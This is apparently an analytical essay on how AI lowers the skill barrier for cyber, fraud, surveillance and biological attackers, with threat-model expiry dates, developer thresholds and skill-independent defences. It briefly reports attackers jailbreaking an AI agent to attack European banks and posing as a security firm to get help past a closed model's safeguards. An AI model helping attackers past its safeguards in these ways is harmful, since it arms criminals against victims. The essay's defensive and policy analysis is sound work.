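Some software work has also depended on skilled attackers for longer than the rest. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to build tools such as malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. That later stage requires the attacker to react to an unfamiliar live system. The study ended before ARTEX appeared, so the gap may have narrowed since.

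Software can also do some of the work of handling money. Greig reports that Amazon found attackers using live deepfake video to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. A gang that can open accounts in false names needs fewer people to move its money.

### Was skill the bottleneck?

Suppose an attack takes one person 100 hours, and AI takes over 80 of them. The other 20 hours remain, so the attacker can carry out at most five attacks in the time that one used to take. In general,

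largest possible increase = total hours ÷ hours that AI leaves untouched.

| Invented example | Hours left per attack | Attacks per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 1 |
| AI cuts the 80 hours to 8 | 28 | 3.6 |
| AI cuts the 80 hours to nothing | 20 | 5 |
| AI also halves the other 20 hours | 10 | 10 |

Once AI has eliminated the first 80 hours of work, making it better at that part adds no more attacks. Halving the last 20 hours then adds five attacks, more than the four gained by eliminating the first 80.

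The fivefold limit assumes the attacker can spend the hours saved on the rest of the job. A gang whose only money launderer is already fully busy cannot increase its output by automating everyone else's work.

The Golden Gate Institute, a nonprofit that studies the effects of AI, applies similar reasoning to whole attacks in *Attack Chain Analyses*, an undated draft. It asks why criminals who carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind every week don't carry out 2,000. One possible reason is what the institute calls a rate-limiting step, which gets harder the more often attackers do it, for example because they run out of easy targets. Another is an outside reaction that grows as attacks increase, such as police attention. The institute concludes that AI will greatly increase attacks only if it helps with every rate-limiting step, no outside reaction stops the growth, and defenders gain less from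 the same advance.

The institute's analysis of denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by overloading it, shows why AI's effect has to be assessed separately for each type of attack. The crude version floods the site with junk traffic from thousands of hijacked computers. Attackers are short of computers to hijack and of unprotected victims worth extorting, and AI supplies neither, so the institute expects little growth. A subtler version imitates real visitors, for instance by filling in forms. Adapting it to each site takes skilled labour, so the institute expects AI to make it more common.

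The draft is based on judgement rather than measurement, and it may underrate how hard it is to get paid. It says collecting the money is not always a bottleneck, because criminals can take cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency makes a ransom easier to receive, but it doesn't make the victim willing to pay, as the South Korean group seems to have discovered.

In a companion piece, the Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, a security expert said that when an easy new way into a product appears, ransomware gangs scan the whole internet for vulnerable systems and run out of victims within a couple of weeks. Another panellist said that government spies already have the technical ability and are usually limited by the intelligence they need for an operation.

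One practical way to find a bottleneck is to look for the unfinished work that piles up in front of it. The logins the Uber intruders had not tried and the recordings the FBI had not listened to were both signs of a labour shortage. The South Korean group had 8.2 million records and hardly any money, so better hacking tools probably would not have raised its income much.

It also helps to look at how often people who already have the skill attack. If they seldom do, something else must be holding them back, and it may hold back newly equipped people as well. This inference is weaker when the skilled people differ from those AI would equip, as biologists with careers may differ from angry loners.

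### Defences downstream of the model

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had earlier matched the anonymised Netflix ratings to named people, think that making AI refuse harmful requests can never be the main defence against attackers who get their skill from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that whether a task is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks.

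Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a phishing attack on a company. The attacker scans social media for employees who have posted personal details, writes them persuasive emails and uses the passwords he collects. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. The steps become an attack only when the attacker's own software combines them. A model restricted enough to prevent this would refuse much ordinary work. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the attempt to "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things".

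They would put the main defences downstream of the model, where the attack meets its target. For phishing, that means email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training. For biological weapons, it means screening purchases. They point out that such protections developed over decades against human attackers, and want to strengthen them for AI. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

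Much of the hacking evidence supports them. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that early in 2026 an attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries without exploiting any flaw in them. He found login pages open to the internet and guessed weak passwords. A second login step would have blocked those guesses whichever AI he used.

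But in several of the six cases there were hardly any later defenses to strengthen, because the attacker's lack of skill or time was itself the protection. A small company's forgotten supplier portal went unrepaired for years because nobody competent had a reason to attack it. No filter stops a stranger from trying to identify who wrote a set of old forum posts. A Uyghur speaker has even less protection, because the government that wants to listen also controls the phone network.

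Existing downstream protections may have been tuned to the old attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor give email filters as an example of downstream protection, but the German university's filter caught almost none of the researchers' phishing emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for distrusting refusals by models still holds in these cases, but their remedy is harder to apply than it sounds, because someone would have to build a defence from nothing. They also concede that training models to refuse can make attacks harder for casual attackers. This matters more here than in most debates about AI, because casual attackers are the people the skill barrier kept out. How long refusals hinder them depends on whether they can get a model that refuses less.

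### Many small harms or one large one

The harm from fraud and ordinary hacking adds up over many attacks, so the average attacker's success rate matters. If 10,000 criminals each make one attempt and their average success rate is 2% instead of 1%, they rob 200 people instead of 100, and it makes little difference which of them improved.

An attacker's skill may be becoming a less useful guide to how dangerous he is. Guru and colleagues gave each banned account a risk score based on the user, the AI's contribution and the possible impact. The score reflects how worrying a case looked to Anthropic rather than how much damage it did. The user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in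 the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise.

One successful biological attack could do more harm than thousands of thefts, and average results can hide the rare person able to carry one out. If AI enabled one novice in 500 to finish a dangerous project and did nothing for the rest, a group of 77 people, the number who had AI in Active Site's trial, would have only about a 14% chance of including such a person. The trial is therefore much better evidence about typical beginners than about exceptional ones.

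The same problem affects safeguards. A filter that stops 95% of the people who try to misuse a model might prevent most small crimes but reduce the risk of a catastrophe by much less, because the 5% who get through are likely to be unusually capable or persistent.

People who were already close to succeeding, such as a disgruntled virologist, also matter more for the worst outcomes. The strongest hacking groups have also adopted the new tools. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, among those using the program to speed up work they already did.

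Surveillance doesn't fit neatly into either category. Reading one private message may do little harm, but a government that can read everyone's messages can change what a whole population dares to say.

### Whether clumsy attackers get caught

AI could also bring in attackers who make mistakes an expert would avoid. If the police caught enough of them, some of the protection would return.

Many attackers were careless. The FortiGate attacker left his plans, his victims' details and stolen passwords unencrypted on a public server, which is how AWS learned so much about him. In June 2026 a beginner who had broken into 14 companies with Claude and OpenAI's Codex turned out to have left "gaping holes" in his own work, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*.

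A French speaker with little technical skill went further that autumn. He typed 1,801 orders in misspelled French and had an AI agent attack more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls over nine days, according to *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026). The security company SOCRadar found his server open, with every order and 10 gigabytes of stolen data on it.

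These cases are weak evidence that beginners usually get caught, because investigators learned of them through the attackers' mistakes. An equally unskilled attacker who remembered to lock his server would not be among them. Finding a server also doesn't mean its owner will be arrested, and in all three cases the break-ins had happened before the discovery.

Some attackers end up in custody or in court. *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that a 15-year-old in Japan faces charges over an attack on Bandai Namco Filmworks that deleted more than 46,000 accounts. He allegedly used ChatGPT to write the software. But police have also caught experienced hackers, and nobody has published arrest rates for them and less skilled attackers.

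AI can also help people hide. Guru and colleagues found that 84% of the banned accounts had used Claude for help evading defences, such as by disguising malware. Hiding malware from a security program is different from hiding from the police. An AI could also easily explain how to lock a server, but a beginner has to know to ask. The novices in the biology laboratory had the same problem.

Even if carelessness leads to more arrests, it may not mean fewer victims. Suppose every break-in carries a 1% chance of leading to an arrest. A criminal can then expect to commit about 100 break-ins before the police catch him, whether those take him ten years or two months. If investigators need several weeks to act on a clue, a fast attacker will commit even more before he is caught. The South Korean ringleader was in detention within ten days of his last reported AI-assisted break-in, but by then he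 had broken into 60 companies.

There are no public cases to judge from of novices using AI for biological attacks. Lone attackers of other kinds have often revealed their plans beforehand because they talked too much, and better technical advice might not change that.

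## How to treat an eroding barrier in a threat model

Nobody has the resources to defend against every attacker, so threat models usually sort attackers into levels by skill and budget. A 2024 RAND report on protecting AI models from theft has five levels. The lowest is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000, and the highest is a state operation with about a thousand skilled people and up to $1 billion. A defender picks a level, prepares for attacks at that level, and accepts the risk from anyone above it.

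A hospital might have an old, obscure appointment system that a skilled person would need about 200 hours to find a way into. The hospital reasons that only a state agency could spare that much skilled time and that no state agency wants its appointment data, so it puts off replacing the system. Its threat model also lists a former patient with a grudge, but at the lowest skill level, among people who can do little more than guess passwords.

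This sorting works because skill takes years to acquire or a lot of money to hire. If the former patient can rent it for the price of an AI subscription, his grudge and small budget stay the same, but he gains an ability that the hospital had attributed to governments. Everyone else on the bottom level gains the same ability on the day somebody releases a better model.

A bigger budget still buys more skill. In a Lyptus Research study of 291 hacking tasks, reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex could manage tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours when it had a budget of two million tokens (the chunks of text that AI companies charge for). With ten million tokens, it could manage tasks that take 10.5 hours. Lyptus found that the length of task AI models can manage doubles every 5.7 months, so using five times as many tokens gained about as much as ten months of progress.

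Moving every attacker to the top level would overcorrect, since AI provides programming skill much more readily than laboratory technique, and it doesn't provide materials. The hospital would do better to list intent, ability and access separately, and to date the ability entry.

### Giving each assumption an expiry date

NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (June 2026) warns that assumptions about cyber risk can expire within months. It asks company boards to reconsider "long-standing trade-offs" and lists five practical measures: exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing security updates faster, replacing unsupported software, restricting who can log in to what, and rehearsing for a break-in. The agencies don't say which assumptions have expired or when the others will, so each organisation has to work that out for itself.

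A threat model can start with a list of all its assumptions about attackers' skill, each stated precisely enough that it could be proven false. For example, "Nobody outside a government can do the 200 hours of skilled work needed to break into the appointment system" is specific enough to check, unlike "Our attackers are unsophisticated."

A threat model should list the evidence beside each assumption, including whether that evidence is a measurement or a judgment and which AI models it concerns. The publication date can be a misleading guide to the models. For example, Active Site published its laboratory trial in February 2026, but participants did most of their work with models from mid-2025.

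If nobody has renewed the assumption with newer evidence by its expiry date, the organisation starts acting as though it were false. Organisations usually keep an old assumption until something goes wrong instead.

Finally, the organisation names an observation that would bring the date forward, and someone to watch for it. The observation should be something a person could notice, such as a test result or a new product. "AI becomes much more capable" is too vague, because people would argue about whether it had happened.

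An organisation that allows itself several weeks to install updates is relying on attackers to be slower than that, and this assumption no longer holds. The repair for a security flaw is sometimes public before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn such repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each (reported in its collection of studies, *Open-weight models*).

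The table applies the method to the hospital and to three cases from elsewhere. The choice of dates is a judgement, and the next part explains the choice for the hospital.

| Assumption | Evidence | Expiry date | What would bring the date forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private attacker can do 200 hours of skilled hacking on one small hospital | Tests of public models, November 2026 | October 2027 | A public model reaches 100 hours before June 2027 |
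| We have weeks to install a published security fix | Past experience | Expired by October 2026 | Already happened |
| AI doesn't help beginners finish difficult laboratory work | A trial of mid-2025 models | Early 2026 | A trial with newer models finds a clear gain |
| Police cannot search Uyghur phone calls in bulk | Commercial models' poor results | Six months after the latest test | A tender for Uyghur speech software |

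The laboratory assumption has expired because no newer trial has renewed it, although nobody has shown it to be false.

Even a careful measurement may soon be out of date. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too. Someone using the November estimate to plan a year ahead would have expected task length to grow 2.8-fold, but the February estimate implies 5.9-fold growth.

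### When could AI do the 200 hours?

The hospital's date comes from METR, which measures AI systems by their time horizons. METR gives a system a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cyber security, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time it takes skilled people, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it; AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

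Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put public models at up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the wait for a longer horizon is

months = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon).

For the hospital, going from 27 to 200 hours requires about a 7.4-fold increase, or 2.9 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a public model would reach 200 hours in about 10.4 months, at the start of October 2027.

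The strongest public models come with safeguards, so an attacker who can't get past them has to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability. Adding that lag gives 16 to 17 months, or the spring of 2028. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from its earlier estimate of six to ten. The low end of the July range would bring the date forward to February. For abilities in general, Epoch found an average lag of only four months in the first part of 2026.

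AISI describes the lag as preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models on their own systems before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. The hospital can count on the extra months only if the closed models' safeguards hold. Attackers have got help from a closed model by posing as a security firm, so October 2027 is the safer date to plan for.

Work has to start before the date by which the assumption fails. If replacing the appointment system takes nine months, the hospital has to begin in January 2027. If it timed the work to open-weight models instead, it could begin as late as about July.

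### How far off the date might be

The calculation looks more exact than it is. The table shows how the 10.4 months would change under other figures.

| Change to the calculation | Months until a public model reaches 200 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 10.4 |
| The present horizon is really 62 hours | 6.1 |
| The present horizon is really 12 hours | 14.7 |
| Horizons double every 5.7 months | 16.5 |
| Horizons double every 1.8 months | 5.2 |
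| The hospital's system is like work on which horizons are 33 times shorter | 28.6 |

The 62 and 12 hours are METR's figure multiplied and divided by 2.3. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that errors in the human working times could move the horizons that far in either direction. An error that large moves the hospital's date by only about four months, because horizons grow so quickly. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it did, that bias could make the doubling time wrong too.

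Two hundred hours is also far beyond anything public models have managed, so the calculation relies on the trend continuing. METR (2026) noted that its earlier set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that multiplying the human time by the same factor didn't always add the same difficulty. The tenfold step from three minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. The easy stretch ended at about half an hour, so it doesn't explain the latest gains, but there could be another easy or hard stretch between 27 hours and 200.

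The trend could also speed up. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic, in a filing for its stock market listing, said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The threshold is met when overall progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. If horizons then doubled twice as fast, the hospital would have about five months.

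By definition, half of all attempts fail at the 50% horizon. METR's data suggest that retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent. On tasks near its horizon of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, two attempts per task would raise its success rate from 50% to about 58%, compared with 75% if attempts were independent. No number of attempts could raise it above 67%. The former patient, who wants to break into one hospital, might therefore fail however often he tried, while a thief could move on to another hospital.

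METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse when success depended on judgement. When models were asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

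*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures on AI's use inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's trend, at 80% reliability. For the same models, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also found that the gap was growing. If breaking into the hospital were like research at OpenAI, the date would move to 2029 at the earliest.

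METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete seems a reasonable guide to how soon AI could break into a network, but a poor guide to when it could run the whole crime. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelance contractors, who know little about the project they are joining, and a hacker in a stranger's network is in a similar position. Getting in is also fairly easy to check, because the attacker can see whether the login works, and AI companies can train models more easily on tasks with checkable results. It is much harder to check whether an intruder can stay hidden for months or has judged a stolen file's worth correctly. The trend is of very little use for predicting when AI could do laboratory work.

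### Novices and experts in the developers' frameworks

AI developers also have threat models, and the largest publish frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and require stronger protections once a model has them. For biological weapons, the trigger usually depends on how much the model would help people at a given skill level. The table summarises three versions from 2025.

| Framework | Threshold for less capable attackers | Threshold for experts |
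|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help for people with a basic relevant background to create a known threat | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the work with no person involved |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon | Substantial help for a moderately funded state programme with expert teams |
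| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | None separate from this |

In its lower threshold, OpenAI uses "novice" to mean someone with a basic technical background in the subject. Many participants in the novice trials had less training. A trial in which complete beginners fail is therefore weak evidence that a model is below the threshold, because somewhat better prepared people might succeed with the same help.

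Google DeepMind classifies attackers by their resources rather than their education, which makes sense when attackers can pay for skills they lack. But cheap AI also changes what an attacker with "low resources" can buy, so that term will need updating too.

The thresholds for experts mostly concern new weapons or state programmes, so they leave out a disgruntled virologist working alone who could use AI to save six months on a known virus. OpenAI's two thresholds could both miss a model that gave him this help but was too hard for a beginner to use. Anthropic's upper threshold includes speeding up existing work, but only for states.

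OpenAI's threshold for hacking is different because it includes removing the bottlenecks that stop attackers from operating on a larger scale. It therefore covers expert groups that are short of labour, such as the one behind the ConnectWise attack, as well as beginners.

These documents change often, so anyone who relies on a company's threshold should record which version they mean. Anthropic's latest policy, for example, took effect in July 2026, according to Cotra.

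### Anthropic acts before it is sure

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections its policy required for models past the lower threshold, although it had not established that Opus 4 was past that threshold. The protections included filters that check conversations for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model.

Anthropic had been able to rule out the danger for every earlier model, but explained that it could not do so for Opus 4. In one test, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The test covered only written plans, so it could not settle whether the model gave significant practical help. Anthropic decided to protect the model first and continue investigating.

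The reasoning is easy to express as a sum. Protections are worth adding when

probability that the model is dangerous × harm the protections would prevent > cost of the protections.

If safeguards on a dangerous model would prevent harm 20 times their cost, they are worth having when there is more than a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. A developer who waits until it is 95% sure is treating an unnecessary filter as a much worse mistake than an unprotected dangerous model.

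Filters block some legitimate biology work, and building them takes staff away from other projects. But Anthropic could relax the protections later if they proved unnecessary. A developer that has published an open-weight model cannot reverse that decision, because people keep their copies. AISI calls the risk of misuse from dangerous open-weight models "persistent and irreversible".

The novice trial that summer found no clear gain from AI, but it does not show that Anthropic acted too soon. It was too small to settle whether AI helps novices, and its results came nine months after the decision. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent with its stronger biological protections although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

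Both companies had been assuming that their models could not give a novice much help. In the terms of the expiry-date method, they stopped relying on that assumption when they could no longer renew it, without waiting for proof that it was false.

### Three simpler policies

Keeping track of expiry dates takes work, and a precise date can make people more confident than the evidence justifies. Simpler policies exist, but each can do serious harm when it is wrong.

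An organisation could avoid estimating attackers' skill by assuming that every attacker is an expert. For some defences this costs almost nothing extra. A second login step is worth having whether the person guessing passwords is a spy or a teenager. But in biology, a supplier that treated every customer as a possible weapons scientist would hold up a great deal of ordinary research. A hospital that assumed every attacker was an expert might spend money it needed for nurses on protection against spies.

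Treating every attacker as an expert can also lead people to discard useful defences. A filter that stops only beginners looks worthless under this policy, even though beginners are the people AI newly equips. The policy also ignores the number of attackers. A bank that is ready for a brilliant fraudster may still have too few investigators to handle thousands of mediocre ones.

A developer could instead count only the risk that its model adds, by comparing what people can do with the model to what they could do without it. This is the right comparison for deciding whether to release the model, because it keeps the developer from blaming AI for thefts that would have happened anyway and from banning answers that are already in textbooks. It is much less useful to the hospital, which has to deal with the whole risk, whatever its source.

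Added risk also depends on the baseline. Suppose each new model makes 10% more people capable of some attack than the model before it. Each increase is modest, but after ten releases the number of capable people is 2.6 times what it was. OpenAI's framework addresses this by comparing its models with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. But the framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. That may be reasonable for one company, since its own restraint would then prevent less harm. If all the companies reason this way, the least careful one determines how strict the others are.

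The remaining policy is to wait for incidents and respond to them. It avoids spending money on dangers that never arrive, and it can work for fraud and ordinary hacking, where attacks are frequent and most victims recover. But defenders learn only after the first victims have been harmed. Even then they may not learn much, because agencies seldom publish how skilled an attacker was, and a threat model depends on that information.

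Waiting to see whether a rare catastrophe happens is a poor way to learn whether its risk has increased. In Righetti's model of lone biological attackers, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance of a decade without an epidemic would be about 99% at the lower rate and about 90% at the higher one, so a quiet decade would be weak evidence about whether the risk had increased sevenfold.

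## Defences that do not depend on the attacker's skill

A defence does not depend on a shortage of skilled attackers if it would still work when every attacker was an expert with unlimited patience. A hospital's old appointment system fails this test if it is safe only because nobody competent has had time to break in. A backup disk in a locked cupboard passes, because a hacker on another continent can't reach it, however skilled they are.

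A defence does not depend on the attacker's skill if it still works against someone who has skill and time but no extra materials or legal powers. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) describes an experiment in which two people with physics doctorates designed plausible nuclear weapons using only published literature. Getting the nuclear material is much harder. Controls on that material protect against people who already know how to build a bomb, so they would still work if AI taught everyone how.

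Most defences are only partly independent of the attacker's skill. A defence that relies on attackers being unskilled may still be worth having, but that assumption, like any other about skill, needs a date after which defenders stop relying on it.

### Breaking into computers

A system's attack surface is the set of parts an outsider can reach, and shrinking it is often the cheapest improvement. The hospital could take the appointment system off the internet and let staff reach it only through a maintained login service. Even an expert would then have to get past that service instead of attacking a neglected appointment system directly. This does less against an intruder who comes in through a trusted supplier, as ConnectWise's customers discovered.

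Installing a security update removes a flaw whether the attacker is an expert or a beginner, but somebody has to find the flaw first. AI is now very good at finding flaws. Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 in the Firefox browser, and Bobby Holley of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, argues that flaws are finite, so defenders can eventually remove them all. Rescorla thinks Holley may eventually be right but expects attackers to stay ahead for some time. Mozilla had early access to Mythos, but most developers get a new model at the same time as attackers. An attacker can also use a flaw as soon as he finds it, while a defender has to write a repair and wait for people to install it.

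Rescorla also notes that software maintainers are receiving duplicate reports from researchers who use AI to look for flaws. He takes this as a sign that attackers will find the same flaws too. It may also be mildly good news, because the overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist:

total flaws ≈ (found by defenders × found by attackers) ÷ found by both.

If defenders find 100 flaws and attackers find 50, of which 40 are the same, the estimated total is 125. The true total is likely to be higher, because both sides probably find the easy flaws first, which inflates the overlap. After the defenders fix the flaws they found, the attackers still have ten and need only one that works.

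Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust block nearly all errors in which a program reads or writes outside the piece of memory set aside for it. Programs written in C can contain these memory errors, and attackers can use them to take control. Google reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after it moved most new development to memory-safe languages.

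Rewriting old software used to cost too much, but AI is making it cheaper. Engineers used Anthropic's Fable model to move Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, to Rust in less than two weeks. Rescorla cautions that Bun was not written in C, and that engineers can't carefully review so much new code and have to trust it. A rewrite could remove memory errors but introduce other kinds of mistakes, and memory safety does not protect against weak passwords.

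In formal verification, engineers write down exactly what a program must and must not do, then produce a mathematical proof, which a computer checks, that the code obeys. In 2015 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave professional hackers six weeks and inside access to the computers of an unmanned helicopter whose critical software had been formally verified, and they failed to take control. But a proof covers only what the engineers thought to specify, and producing one can take years of work. Proving that one small operating-system kernel was correct, with under 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce this work, and because a computer checks the proofs, nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning.

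Nobody can rewrite or verify everything at once. Rescorla would start with critical systems, such as hospitals and water supplies, and with free software used in many products. Both tend to have very little money for security.

### Fraud

Phishing works because a password is just as valid when a thief types it. A passkey removes that weakness. The user's phone or computer creates two mathematically linked keys for each website, keeps the private one and gives the website the public one. When the user logs in, the device signs a random number from the website with the private key, but only for the web address where it created the key. A perfect copy of a bank's login page at a different address can't get a signature, because the device has no key for that address. The user can't type the private key into the wrong page either, because he never knows it.

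Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring physical security keys, which work much like passkeys. The count is Google's own, but the company attracts expert attackers. About one in ten of the German university's staff clicked on its AI-written emails. If they had been using passkeys, a click on a false login page would not have given away a password.

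A passkey does not protect customers whom a scammer has persuaded to log in and send money themselves, but their bank can delay the payment. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to four working days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay gives staff time to call the customer and relatives time to notice the scam, however well the scammer writes. But many victims would still confirm the payment, since most of the people the FBI warned during cryptocurrency scams had not realised they were being scammed.

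Banks will look harder for fraud if they lose money when they miss it. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The receiving bank's share matters because that bank holds the thief's account, and fraud gangs are short of capacity to move the money.

Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a year, of which 1,000 are frauds averaging £2,000. A new check would cost 5p per payment and stop 60% of the frauds.

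| Invented example: share of losses the bank bears | Bank saves | Check costs | Net gain to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £500,000 | −£500,000 |
| Half | £600,000 | £500,000 | £100,000 |
| All | £1.2 million | £500,000 | £700,000 |

The check prevents £1.2 million of theft in every row, but a bank that bears none of the losses has no financial reason to buy it. Making banks liable also has drawbacks. Customers who expect a refund may take less care, although the British rule lets banks refuse refunds to those who were grossly negligent. Banks may also close the accounts of customers who merely look risky. The rule does not cover cryptocurrency.

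Imitated voices need a different check. Rescorla describes a mother who paid $15,000 after a caller with a faked version of her daughter's voice claimed to be in legal trouble, and a Swiss businessman who transferred several million francs to someone using his business partner's cloned voice. Telephone companies in some countries now attach a digital signature to calls to certify the number they come from, and a better imitation doesn't help a caller fake it. But the signature doesn't protect a frightened parent who believes that her daughter has lost her phone and is calling from a stranger's, and Rescorla expects no complete solution.

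### Surveillance and anonymous accounts

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys to a message, so the company that carries it sees only scrambled text. A shortage of translators protects Uyghur speakers' messages until software can translate Uyghur. Encryption would still protect them after that, because it works in any language and a translation model can't read scrambled text. After the Chinese group Salt Typhoon broke into American telephone companies, CISA advised senior officials in December 2024 to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging.

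Encryption protects messages in transit, but it doesn't hide public posts or help once somebody else controls the phone. A government can also do things that the expert in the test can't. China has blocked Signal, an encrypted messaging app, since 2021, and police in Xinjiang have made residents install monitoring software. So the people who have relied most on the language barrier are among those least able to replace it with encryption.

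Companies can also protect people by not keeping data about them. When an American grand jury demanded a user's records from Signal in 2016, the organisation could supply only the dates the user had joined and last connected, because it kept nothing else. However capable AI models become, they cannot search records that do not exist. Deleting old company email is also almost the only lasting defence against blackmail based on it. If a firm deletes most messages after two years, an intruder has two years of messages to search for secrets instead of twenty.

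Deletion has drawbacks, since courts, auditors and fraud investigators need old records. It also comes too late for much of what people have already posted under lasting usernames. Websites can slow bulk matching by making users' entire histories harder to download, but a patient expert could still read one person's posts one at a time.

The remaining defence is the law. Legal limits work regardless of the watcher's skill, but someone must be able to enforce them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's phone location records. Judges can enforce that rule by throwing out evidence obtained without a warrant. Limits on private companies are harder to enforce across borders. Clearview AI, an American firm, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition service. The Dutch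 privacy regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, after similar fines in Italy, Greece and France, but Clearview has no office in the European Union and denies that EU law applies to it.

A law could forbid employers from firing someone over an AI's unverified guess about who wrote a review. A fired employee could then sue the company, which is easy to find and has assets to pay damages. The same law would do little against a stalker, and nothing against a government that controls its own courts.

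### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order synthetic DNA by post. Suppliers can screen an order by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Because screening examines the order and not the customer's knowledge, it can stop a virologist as well as a beginner.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA has not worked reliably. Researchers at MIT placed a test order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 providers filled it, according to Amodei. Kevin Esvelt, who runs the researchers' laboratory, writes in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that even companies that screened orders shipped the fragments. The test did not measure whether the recipient could make a virus from them, which is considerably harder than obtaining them. Esvelt would have companies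 send dangerous sequences only to researchers whose work a biosafety authority has approved.

American rules changed on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a policy that will take full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone who receives federal money for life science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and use screening software that NIST, the government's standards agency, has tested. The machines must not run jobs that the software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

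The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover the whole market, but as of early December neither had become law. A later president could also revise the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on funding.

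Other governments are at different stages. The table combines information from *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) and *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (The Star, 2026).

| Place | State of the rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Proposed law for all suppliers, with fines up to 5% of global revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
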